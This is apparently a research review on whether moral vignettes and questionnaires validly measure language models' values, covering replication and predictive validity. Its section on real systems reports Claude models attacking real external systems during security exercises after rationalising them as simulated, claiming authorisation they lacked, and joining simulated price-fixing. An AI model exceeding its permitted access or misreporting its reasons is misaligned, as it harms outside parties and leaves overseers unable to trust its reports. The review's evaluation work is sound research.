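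Their central argument concerns vignettes that nobody has tested on people. Suppose a model that has matched human averages in the past gives a surprising judgement of one. People might share that judgement, or the model might have reacted to some odd feature of the text. The only way to find out is to ask people. An unsurprising judgement may slightly raise a researcher's confidence, but so may many other sources of information that don't count as experimental data. Even with better models, researchers would still need to ask people, because moral opinion changes. American attitudes to gay rights shifted quickly in the 2000s, and a model trained before such a shift would reflect the earlier attitudes.

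Lin reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, later published as *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. Developers try to make models more accurate and helpful than the average person, so there is no reason to assume that a model's answers are average. Checking whether they are requires the human data that the model was supposed to replace. Lin nevertheless rejects the 2023 article's claim that a model can act as only a single participant. Lin objects that this treats the model as having one mind, when it can produce many viewpoints depending on the prompt. That is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but a range of viewpoints is not necessarily a representative sample. Lin's later review describes models as neither individuals nor populations, which fits the evidence better.

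Defenders can point to simulations based on much richer information. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of social simulation, describes a project that gave models interview transcripts from 1,052 Americans. The simulated individuals predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. This is a strong result for those people and questions, though it relied on first interviewing every participant.

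However, good average accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate conclusions. *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post by Jessica Hullman, explains that small errors can distort a result if they are related to the variable under study. If a model predicts young people's ratings perfectly and old people's ratings half a point too strictly, its overall average will be close, but its estimate of the age difference will be off by half a point.

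The more defensible proposal is to combine simulated answers with human ones and correct for the difference. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper Hullman co-wrote, calls this statistical calibration. In its simplest form:

estimate = average prediction for a large group + average of (human answer − prediction) in a random subsample

If the model predicts an average rating of 5.2 for 10,000 people, and its predictions for 300 of them who actually answered are 0.7 too high on average, the corrected estimate is 4.5. The human answers remove the model's bias, and the predictions can make the estimate more precise. The gains in precision have been modest because much of the variation in human answers is noise that no model can predict. Hullman reports increases in effective sample size of at most about 15%, which would make 300 participants as informative as 345. Calibration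 doesn't help someone studying the model's own values, since the 0.7 points it removes might be what they want to measure.

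## Whether answers to vignettes predict behaviour

Anyone who wants to rely on a model's own values needs to know whether its answers predict its behaviour. Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict behaviour outside the test. Human vignettes have a mixed record, partly because researchers have tested different kinds of prediction. A survey can correctly predict how often people do something, how much one detail of the situation changes what they do, or which people are most likely to do it, and still fail at the other two.

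### Swiss votes and German job applications

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to give citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot, so they were in effect answering vignettes with real consequences. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used the results to estimate how much each attribute of an applicant affected the vote. In 2014 the researchers asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants described by the same seven attributes.

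Some respondents read a paragraph about each applicant, which is the usual vignette format. Others saw the attributes in a grid, called a conjoint. Respondents saw either one applicant at a time or two together. The table compares four of the designs with the real votes. The correlation is between the rejection rates that the survey implied for the actual applicants and those that the real votes implied.

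| Design | Average error across 21 effects | Largest error | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 points | 9 points | .75 | 56% |
| Paragraph, two applicants | 3 points | 15 points | .49 | 63% |
| Table, one applicant | 5 points | 19 points | .49 | 70% |
| Paragraph, one applicant | 4 points | 17 points | .44 | 72% |

In the real votes, rejection rates were 15 to 19 percentage points higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired table reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but it showed no statistically clear penalty for any country of origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people paid more attention when they could compare two applicants. Every estimated effect also shrinks towards zero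 when some respondents accept every applicant.

Even the best design predicted a rejection rate of 21%, when voters actually rejected 37% of applicants. The results also depended on who the respondents were. When students and staff at a university in Zurich chose between paired applicants, they did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav origin, and the largest error rose to 28 percentage points.

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, compared employers' survey answers with their treatment of applicants for real vacancies. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers in Germany who were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. The overall invitation rates were similar, at 54% for the real vacancies and 59% in the survey, although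 the survey also included some less qualified applicants. But a Turkish name lowered the chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points and made no difference in the survey.

Employers may have wanted to look unprejudiced, but this can't explain all of the mismatch, because the survey also mispredicted the effect of a less sensitive attribute. Applicants who had dropped out of university did 5 points worse in the survey than applicants who had never gone. With the real vacancies they did 2.8 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey was no more accurate among employers who took longer to answer or who scored low on a measure of socially desirable responding.

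Möller and Petzold reviewed 16 comparisons of this kind in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* They found that vignettes often identify what influences behaviour when social norms are weak or the action costs little, but mislead when norms are strong and costs are high. This fits the two studies fairly well, since voting against an applicant in a secret ballot costs a voter nothing, whereas an interview costs an employer time and money. But the two studies also differed in their respondents, formats and topics, so costs may not be the main reason for the different results.

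### A choice about real mice

Unlike those two studies, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether a person's answers predict that person's own behaviour. Students first judged ten hypothetical trolley-type dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other one. An experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

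Of the students who read about the mice, 34% chose not to redirect the shock, compared with 16% of those who faced the real cages. Students who had approved more of sacrificing one to save several in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would redirect the shock (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relation). Among students who faced the real choice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically significant, but those who had approved more of such sacrifices reported less doubt and discomfort about the choice.

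Two critics, Evans and Brandt, pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference between the groups. The published figures allow a rough check. The logarithms of the two odds ratios are 0.76 and 0.30, and their standard errors are about 0.35 and 0.36. The difference is therefore 0.46, with a standard error of:

√(0.35² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.50

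A difference smaller than its standard error could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the real choice runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so there may be no relation, or one as strong as for the hypothetical choice. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that the study was too small to settle this, though they still thought it more likely that hypothetical judgements relate less strongly to real behaviour.

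In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a later study from the same group, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or give it to a third person instead. Hypothetical answers moderately predicted these choices, according to the paper's summary. Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Standard dilemmas don't include an earlier choice, so answers to them can't predict how one will affect people's decisions.

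Plunkett and Greene defended trolley dilemmas by arguing that researchers use them to study the processes behind moral judgement, such as why people treat the footbridge and switch cases differently, and not to rank individuals. This is a good defence of much of the psychology. Personal force could influence moral judgement even if people's ratings of the footbridge case did not predict what they would do on a bridge. But the defence does not cover using vignettes to choose between language models, which requires the test to rank the models correctly.

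### Test scores and what models write

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested whether human questionnaires rank models correctly. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires and then a related task for each. For the sexism questionnaire, the task was writing reference letters for men and women; for the racism questionnaire, recommending neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race; and for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, giving advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work.

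The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. When the researchers rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as a group of 150 people in the United States. Reversing the order of the answer options caused far more trouble. Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items. The scores nevertheless related to each other roughly as they do in people:

| Pair of scores | Correlation across models |
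|---|---|
| Sexism and racism | .47 |
| Respect for authority and "benevolent" sexism, which portrays women as pure but in need of protection | .43 |
| Concern for fairness and hostile sexism | −.37 |

When Jung and colleagues compared the models' test scores with their behaviour on the tasks, every correlation was negative or weakly positive. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models with more biased output tended to have less biased scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth and kindness in its letters for women. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

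Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger responses learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A model could then learn to reject prejudiced statements without learning to treat people equally. Answer format could also contribute to the difference between questionnaire answers and task behaviour, since the questionnaires offered fixed options and the tasks allowed free text.

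The evidence that these scores can't be trusted is stronger than the evidence that they should be read in reverse. The comparison included only 16 models, because one did not follow the task instructions well enough, and in a sample that small a correlation has to reach about .50 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The tasks are also imperfect measures. A program scored the letters by counting stereotyped words, and calling a woman warm is not the same as thinking less of her, although such wording can affect hiring. The fault could therefore lie in the questionnaire, the task or both.

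Jung and colleagues cite four other studies with similar results. In one of them, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues report a mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

An earlier comparison, by Nunes and colleagues, covered only moral judgement. They found only a weak link between GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's abstract values and their ratings of 68 vignettes, and called the mismatch hypocrisy. For example, a model might rate fairness as very important but rate an athlete's shortcut to win a marathon as not at all wrong. But rating the athlete is still a judgement about someone else's conduct, so even a perfect match would not have shown what either model would do. Nunes and colleagues argued that researchers have only a language model's textual declarations to analyse. That was reasonable for the chatbots they tested, but many newer models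 can also run programs, send messages and change files.

### What counts as behaviour for a model

A model's behaviour can be a choice it states in text, an action it takes with software tools in a simulation, or its conduct in real use. The boundary between text and action has limited importance because text can itself be conduct. When a user asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague, the chatbot's advice is conduct, and someone could lose a job because of it. People also give models the task of writing reference letters. A model's statement that women deserve equal treatment doesn't show how fairly it writes those letters.

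Simulations let researchers observe choices that would be dangerous or rare in real use. In a staged safety scenario, researchers invent a setting, give the model a goal and some tools, and make the goal conflict with a rule or someone's interests, as in the coding task where Højmark and colleagues made o3 promise not to use a tool. Such scenarios can reveal gaps between stated values and actions that a questionnaire would not. For instance, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

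A staged safety scenario is a vignette in which the model can act. Researchers decide which facts the model sees, how obvious the conflict is and how the model can resolve it. If the model can succeed only by breaking a rule, the result shows what it does under that pressure, but not how often it would face such pressure in deployment. Researchers can also change the wording until the model does something alarming, then report that version. Like a written dilemma, the scenario may contain cues that it is a test.

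*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes a broader criticism of research on scheming, which is a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with those it is supposed to have. The paper compares this research with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

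How much this criticism weakens a staged scenario depends on the claim it is used to support. One well-documented transcript is enough to show that a model can deceive someone under certain conditions, and a developer may want to fix the problem even if it is rare. But one transcript can't show how often the model deceives people, or that it has a lasting goal that explains the deception. To support the claim about a goal, researchers would have to state in advance how the model would act if it had the goal and how it would act if it were merely following the prompt too literally, then run versions of the scenario in which those actions differ.

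### Real systems treated as a test

Most discussions of evaluation awareness concern the risk that a model will recognise a test and behave better than usual. A model can also behave worse because it mistakes a real situation for a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

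Anthropic first said in July that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise because it falsely believed they were. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The main evidence comes from Claude Mythos 5. Researchers took the output the model had received at each step and showed it, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the same model. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement at only 1% of steps. It described the output as part of a simulation at 72% of steps and did not address the question at the other 27%. At one point it wrote that the planned attack would be wrong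 if the system was real, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and continued.

The model would probably have given the right answer if a vignette had asked whether it was acceptable to attack a real company's systems during an exercise. A researcher put a similar question to another Claude model, interrupting it to ask what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real. It replied that it would stop immediately, then added that the target was inside the exercise. A model at work has to establish the facts that a vignette would state, and it may interpret them in whatever way lets it finish the task. Although a model pays no interview costs, stopping can mean failing the task, which may have a similar effect on its choices.

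To find out what was driving the behaviour, researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan, signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

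Claude Opus 4.7's explanations were a better guide to its actions. When asked, it said in 89% of cases that its target was a real company, but in 75% of cases it also said that it had authorisation. If those statements reflected what was driving its actions, more evidence that the company was real should have made little difference, while evidence that it lacked permission should have stopped it. The results followed that pattern:

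| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 kept acting against the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the user forbidding access | 0% |

A model's stated reasons sometimes predict which changes will affect its behaviour. But the 75% figure was not robust. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, it answered every time that it had none.

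The model's answers also depended on when it was questioned. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. When it carried out the plan, more than a thousand steps later, it almost never did. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Models answer most vignettes once, at the start of a fresh session, which is where this model was most likely to acknowledge a problem.

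These experiments avoid some of the faults that Summerfield and colleagues describe, because they compare conditions instead of relying on a striking transcript. But the researchers edited records of actions the model had already taken, which may have made further bad actions more likely, and they used other language models to classify many of the responses. The incidents were also few and unusual. The models had instructions to carry out attacks and ran without the safeguards of the released products, and Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

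Anthropic also built new simulations based on the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was the most worrying model in both the simulations and the real incidents, but this is weak evidence that the simulations predict behaviour, because the researchers already knew what had happened when they designed them. The 30% is even harder to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

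Anthropic's pre-release tests of the models had given no warning of misconduct this severe. None included a security exercise with mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and no permitted way to succeed.

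## Replication in psychology and replication with models

A vignette study is unlikely to predict behaviour if its result disappears when other researchers repeat it. Since 2011, psychologists and other social scientists have repeated hundreds of published studies, and only about half gave the same result. Researchers who run these experiments on language models therefore can't assume that the human finding is true. Their own methods also allow several of the mistakes that misled psychologists.

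### The human record

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies published in three leading journals in 2008 (*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015). The teams usually chose the last experiment in an article, used the original materials where they could, and asked the original researchers to comment on the replication plans. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from .40 to .20.

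Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tested fewer findings on far more people. They tried to replicate 28 findings, testing each in about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings (54%) replicated. The 14 studies that Park and colleagues later ran on GPT-3.5 came from this project.

A newer project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), covered 274 claims from 164 papers. The researchers found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counted once. The median correlation fell from .25 in the original studies to .10 in the replications. Replication rates ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria for success, so any single rate depends partly on the criterion used.

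The project closest to moral vignettes had a higher success rate. Experimental philosophers study concepts such as intention and blame, often by asking people about short stories. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018), Cova and colleagues repeated 40 of these studies and replicated the results of about 70%. One likely reason for the higher rate is that such studies are cheap, which makes it easier to recruit enough people.

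### Why findings fail

A study has low power if it has only a small chance of detecting a real effect. Low power is most harmful when researchers or journals also report results selectively. Suppose a change to a vignette shifts ratings by 0.2 standard deviations, and many teams test it with 50 people per version. The standard error is 0.2, so an estimate must reach about 0.39 to be significant. Only about 17% of the teams will reach that threshold, and their estimates will average about 0.5. If journals publish only those results, the average published estimate will be two and a half times the true effect. Researchers can also select within a study, by trying several measures or rules for excluding participants and reporting the combination that gave a significant result.

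A replication may also fail because of a hidden moderator, a difference from the original study that affects the result but that nobody recognised as important. The researchers on the 2026 project cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which of Obama's features mattered to the original claim. Hidden moderators probably explain some failures. However, the Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the teams' experience and expertise did, which counts against blaming most failures on unskilled replicators.

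In *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022), Tal Yarkoni argues that even a successful replication can leave a claim unsupported. Like Clark, he objects that psychologists test a few stimuli and then make claims about a whole category. One of his examples is the finding that describing a robber in words makes it harder to recognise him later. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,000 people, but they all used the same robbery video. The result is precise evidence about that video but much weaker evidence about verbal descriptions in general. A claim about personal force that depends on one footbridge story has the same weakness, however many people read it.

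### Repeating human studies with models

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) made an early attempt to repeat experiments with a simulated sample in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They ran four classic studies on several OpenAI models, varying each participant's title and surname in the prompt. The largest model reproduced three of the findings, including one from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave what they thought were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

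The fourth study tested the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's guesses to average out close to the truth because their errors cancel. Models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 made too few errors to show this effect, since most of their simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium.

In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 154 psychological experiments and reproduced 76% of 618 main effects and 47% of 138 interactions. The paper's final version covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models reproduced between 73% and 81% of the main effects, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

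These rates are about twice the Open Science Collaboration's 36%, but they don't show that models are better participants than people. When the original study had found no effect, GPT-4 still produced a significant one in 71.6% of cases, and the three models in the final version did so in 68% to 83%. Some of the original studies may have missed real effects, but GPT-4 clearly often produced significant results whether or not people had. GPT-4's answers were more informative about the direction of effects, since the 76% includes only effects in the same direction as the original.

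Effect sizes also matched poorly. Only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect, and most of its effects were above the original confidence interval. Li Ning, who led the team, attributes the large effects to the small variation within each group of answers, since every simulated participant is the same model.

A model that imitated people perfectly would not reproduce every published effect. If only half of a set of published effects are real, such a model should reproduce about 50% of them. To reach 76%, it would also have to show at least half of the false effects. If 70% of the effects are real, as the record in experimental philosophy might suggest, it would have to show at least a fifth of the false ones. Cui and colleagues compared the models with the original results instead of new human data, so we can't tell from their success rate whether the models imitated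 people accurately or reproduced false findings.

Interactions are harder to reproduce than main effects. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), a study of published experiments on media effects, simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). Human replications show a similar pattern, partly because interactions require more data. This matters for moral vignettes because psychologists often use them to test interactions, such as the one Greene and colleagues found between personal force and harm as a means.

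### How closely average answers match

Counting significant effects does not show whether a model gets their sizes right. In CogGym, the collection of common-sense reasoning experiments, Wu and colleagues instead compared models' average answers with people's on each item, using 258 experiments and 50 models. They measured agreement with R², the square of the correlation between a model's averages and people's. The best model's R² averaged .59 on experiments that used only text.

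To estimate how high a model could reasonably score, the researchers split the human participants at random and checked how well one half's averages predicted the other's. Half a sample gives less precise averages than a full one, so they corrected the result upwards to .93. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of .95 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to an R² of .90, far above .59. One probable reason is that their scenarios ranged from serious wrongs to rescues, while many CogGym experiments compare closely matched cases.

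A low score could also mean that the original data were unreliable or that converting the experiment to a new format had changed it. Wu and colleagues therefore recruited 521 new participants for 15 of the converted experiments. The new human averages fit the original ones with an R² of .84, compared with .62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The .84 is a fairer standard than .93 because the new participants, like the model, took the converted experiment at a different time from the original sample. The gap of .22 is smaller than the comparison with .93 suggests but still substantial.

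The gap does not seem to arise because models are too accurate, which was the problem in the wisdom-of-crowds study. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people answered 79% of questions correctly and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same model could also match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic, so a good average score is a poor guide to how closely a model will match people on any particular set of moral vignettes.

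### Three targets

Whether a replication with a model has succeeded depends on what the researcher wants to learn:

| Target | What the researcher should compare the model's answers with |
|---|---|
| The published effect | The figure in the original article |
| The true human effect | The answers of new, large samples of people |
| The model's disposition | The same model's answers to other vignettes and prompts |

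*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) draws a related distinction between using replication to test whether models can stand in for people and using it to learn how models differ from people. Models that replace participants need to reproduce the true human effect. A study of a model's own values has no such requirement, so a difference from people counts as a finding.

Researchers often measure whether a model matches the published effect because that figure is already available, though few want to know only that. Suppose the published effect of personal force is 0.5 standard deviations, the true effect in people is 0.2, and a model shows 0.5. The model's effect matches the published one but is two and a half times the true human effect. If it stays near 0.5 across new stories and prompts, the model may also have a stable disposition, regardless of the size of the human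 effect.

Confusing a study's reported results with how people actually respond can distort claims about alignment. Some researchers treat similarity to human answers as a sign that a model's moral judgements are sound. If they take the human answers from a study that overstated an effect, they will give a model that reproduces the overstatement a better score than one that responds as people really do.

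### Famous effects that later failed

Findings that failed to replicate in people can help separate the published effect from the true one. If a model shows a famous effect that large samples of people do not, it may have learned the effect from accounts of the original study, since imitating people's responses should not have produced it. Alternatively, the effect may have seemed so plausible to psychologists that a model could also predict it from general knowledge, or the model may really have the disposition that people turned out to lack.

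In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 studies from *Many Labs 2* on four models. Nine of these studies had replicated in people and five had not. They collected 1,000 answers per study at each of several temperatures. Llama 3 8B never reproduced an effect that had failed in people. This is weaker evidence against recall than it may seem, because the model also reproduced at most half of the effects that people do show, and the researchers counted a sample of identical answers as a failed replication. Under that rule, a model that always chose the same option would correctly reject every false finding.

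GPT-4o's results depended on the temperature. The researchers' accuracy figures imply the following counts, which exclude studies that gave unusable answers:

| GPT-4o's temperature | Effects that replicated in people | Effects that failed in people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reproduced 4 of 7 | Reproduced 1 of 3 |
| 1.0 | Reproduced 2 of 6 | Reproduced 3 of 4 |

This experiment included too few failed findings to establish how often models repeat them. *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, by Wong and Maier, reports pilot results that are less favourable to models. When the researchers gave the models personas, the results agreed with *Many Labs 2* in 55.6% of the studies that had replicated but only 14.3% of those that had failed. In the failed studies, the models may have reproduced the discredited effects or shown significant effects in the opposite direction, and the latter would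 not suggest recall.

The test is even weaker if the model's training data included accounts of the failed replication, because either result could then come from recall. *Many Labs 2* came out in 2018, well before developers trained these models. A model that shows no effect may be responding as people do, or it may have learned that psychologists no longer believe the finding. A model that shows the effect may have been trained on many more accounts of the original study than of the failed replication.

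Researchers would learn more from replications that became public only after a model's training cutoff. The project published in April 2026 could supply some for models trained before then, if its individual results hadn't already appeared elsewhere.

### Old arguments about new participants

When a model doesn't show an expected effect, defenders of the effect can say that the prompt was wrong, much as psychologists have blamed hidden moderators for failed replications. Sometimes they are right. GPT-4o rarely agreed to pull the lever in Himmelreich's original prompt, mainly because it refused or gave unclear answers. But this explanation can be used to defend any claim if researchers offer it only after an unwelcome result. They should say in advance which features of the prompt ought to matter, then vary them. If an effect appears under only one prompt, they should limit the claim to that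 prompt.

Choosing among prompts resembles selective analysis. In the earlier example of variance on a seven-point scale, the standard deviation between templates was 0.4 points. A researcher who tried ten such templates and reported the highest average would overstate the typical result by about 0.6 points. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a researcher can easily mistake the template that gave the expected result for the one that best conveyed the task to the model.

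Cui and colleagues had good reasons to change their materials. GPT-4 sometimes struggled with concepts familiar to people or gave identical answers in every run, so they added explanations and told it to simulate diverse populations. Li compares this to highlighting information for people who skim. However, if researchers stop revising once the model agrees with the original study, that stopping rule alone will raise agreement. Aher and colleagues guarded against this by revising a prompt only until nearly all of the model's probability fell on valid answers, and then examining the experimental outcome.

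Researchers can also select results by choosing the model's settings. In three cases, Saynova and colleagues found that changing only the temperature turned a significant effect in the original direction into a significant effect in the opposite direction.

A company can also change a model without changing its name, just as the students at a university change from year to year. Such a change may explain why GPT-4o's answers to Himmelreich's prompt shifted within nine days. Psychologists can record the age and nationality of a new sample, but outside researchers usually can't see what a company has changed in a model. Even when companies announce new models, findings about a few models soon lose relevance, as Wu and colleagues point out.

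### Where the parallel breaks

Researchers with a saved copy of an open-weight model can question exactly the same model again, while psychologists can't bring back the participants from 2008. With the same prompts, settings, software and random seed, the researchers should get almost the same answers. If the answers differ substantially, they can look for a mistake or an unreported setting rather than debate differences between two groups of people. They can also change one word in a prompt and keep everything else fixed, which is impossible with a human participant who remembers the first version.

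Repeating an experiment exactly confirms what the model answered but not what the answers mean. Takemoto's results for Llama 2, for example, held up under repetition but not when the options had new labels. The 2026 project makes a similar point about human studies, where the original and its replication can share the same faulty measure.

Model answers cost little, so researchers can also collect enough of them to avoid most of the problem of low power, at least when estimating how one model responds to one set of prompts. But with thousands of answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so significance is a poor standard of success. Researchers learn more by measuring how large an effect is and how much it varies between vignettes and templates.

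### Reforms that carry over

Psychologists responded to failed replications partly by preregistering studies, which means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. When a human vignette experiment is adapted for a language model, the plan should include the exact prompts, the settings and the treatment of refusals. But preregistration is easier to evade with models. Recruiting 500 people takes money and leaves records, whereas a researcher can question a model 500 times in an afternoon and then register the plan that worked. The plan is more convincing if the researcher could not have tried it beforehand, either because another team will write the vignettes after the plan is registered or because the developer hasn't yet released the model.

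To address Yarkoni's criticism, researchers need more vignettes and templates, not just more answers. They should choose the whole set in advance and report the results for every template, including those where the effect disappears. They can use some vignettes to develop the prompts and hold out the rest for a single final test. If a claim concerns people as well as models, the held-out vignettes also need human ratings. Keeping the held-out vignettes private protects later tests from contamination but prevents other researchers from checking whether the vignettes make sense. An independent group could inspect them while they stay private and publish them when a new set replaces them.

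Archiving is most useful when it includes the model itself. Researchers can save the weights and software of an open-weight model. For a commercial model, they can record the version, date and settings and publish every raw reply, but nobody outside the company can rerun a version after it is withdrawn. Testing an open model alongside a commercial one keeps at least part of the study repeatable. The open model's results need not be worse. Saynova and colleagues found that small open models did about as well as GPT-4o at indicating which findings would replicate.

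CogGym also addresses the complaint that people and models did different experiments. Wu and colleagues store the instructions, items, response scales and order of each study in a standard format, from which software produces both a web page for people and a prompt for models. They checked the converted studies themselves and asked the original researchers whether any difference in presentation could affect participants. When a new model appears, other researchers can rerun the same study on it and collect fresh human answers for comparison. The format does not yet support experiments in which later steps depend on the participant's earlier answers, so it cannot cover most tests of a model that acts over many steps.

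## When a vignette result supports a claim about alignment

Even if researchers can reproduce a vignette result exactly, they still need an argument that connects it to the model's values. Several groups have proposed standards for such arguments. They agree that a test validated on people is not automatically valid for a language model, but disagree about what should replace it.

### Existing proposals

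In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin argues that research on language models needs methods from psychological testing, to establish what a score means, and from experimental design, to establish whether a study supports a causal conclusion. It needs both because a model's reply to a vignette often serves as a measurement and as the outcome of an experiment. Under Lin's "dual-validity framework", stronger claims require more evidence. Researchers who use a model to sort texts mainly have to show that it sorts them accurately and consistently. Those who describe the model itself in psychological terms must also validate the construct. Those who use it to simulate people must show that its replies match data from a defined population, and those who use it to explain human thinking need evidence about its internal processes.

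*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin's practical companion to the framework, sets out six stages, from defining the goal to reporting results within their limits. It advises researchers to name a score after the behaviour it records, and to keep the human term only if they have shown that the test measures the same thing in people and models. In Lin's example, "LLM selfhood" becomes "self-referential response consistency". Under this rule, an average rating of vignettes about cheating would be called "disapproval of described cheating" instead of "fairness".

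Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence means producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. They describe three challenges for anyone testing competence:

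- The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data. Haas and colleagues recommend unfamiliar questions designed to defeat a model's talent for guessing the expected answer. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university, mentions an example involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
- Moral multidimensionality means that the importance of a detail depends on its context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A test should therefore vary both relevant and irrelevant details.
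- Moral pluralism means that standards differ between cultures and areas of life, so a model used worldwide can't be graded against one answer key. The researchers suggest a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures.

The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, by Tom Sühr and co-authors, compares giving a model a personality test with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot was dead. Psychologists calibrated their tests on people, and the traits may not exist in models in the same form. Sühr and his co-authors therefore want constructs based on how models differ from each other. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the thousands available are variants of a few.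 *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raised a related problem with intelligence tests, which is that developers can see the tasks, solve them in the abstract and program the solution.

These proposals differ in how much of the human vocabulary they keep. Sühr and his co-authors would start again with new constructs, while Lin would build "computational analogs" that keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. Haas and colleagues keep the concept of moral competence and ask for evidence that a model responds to the right reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it.

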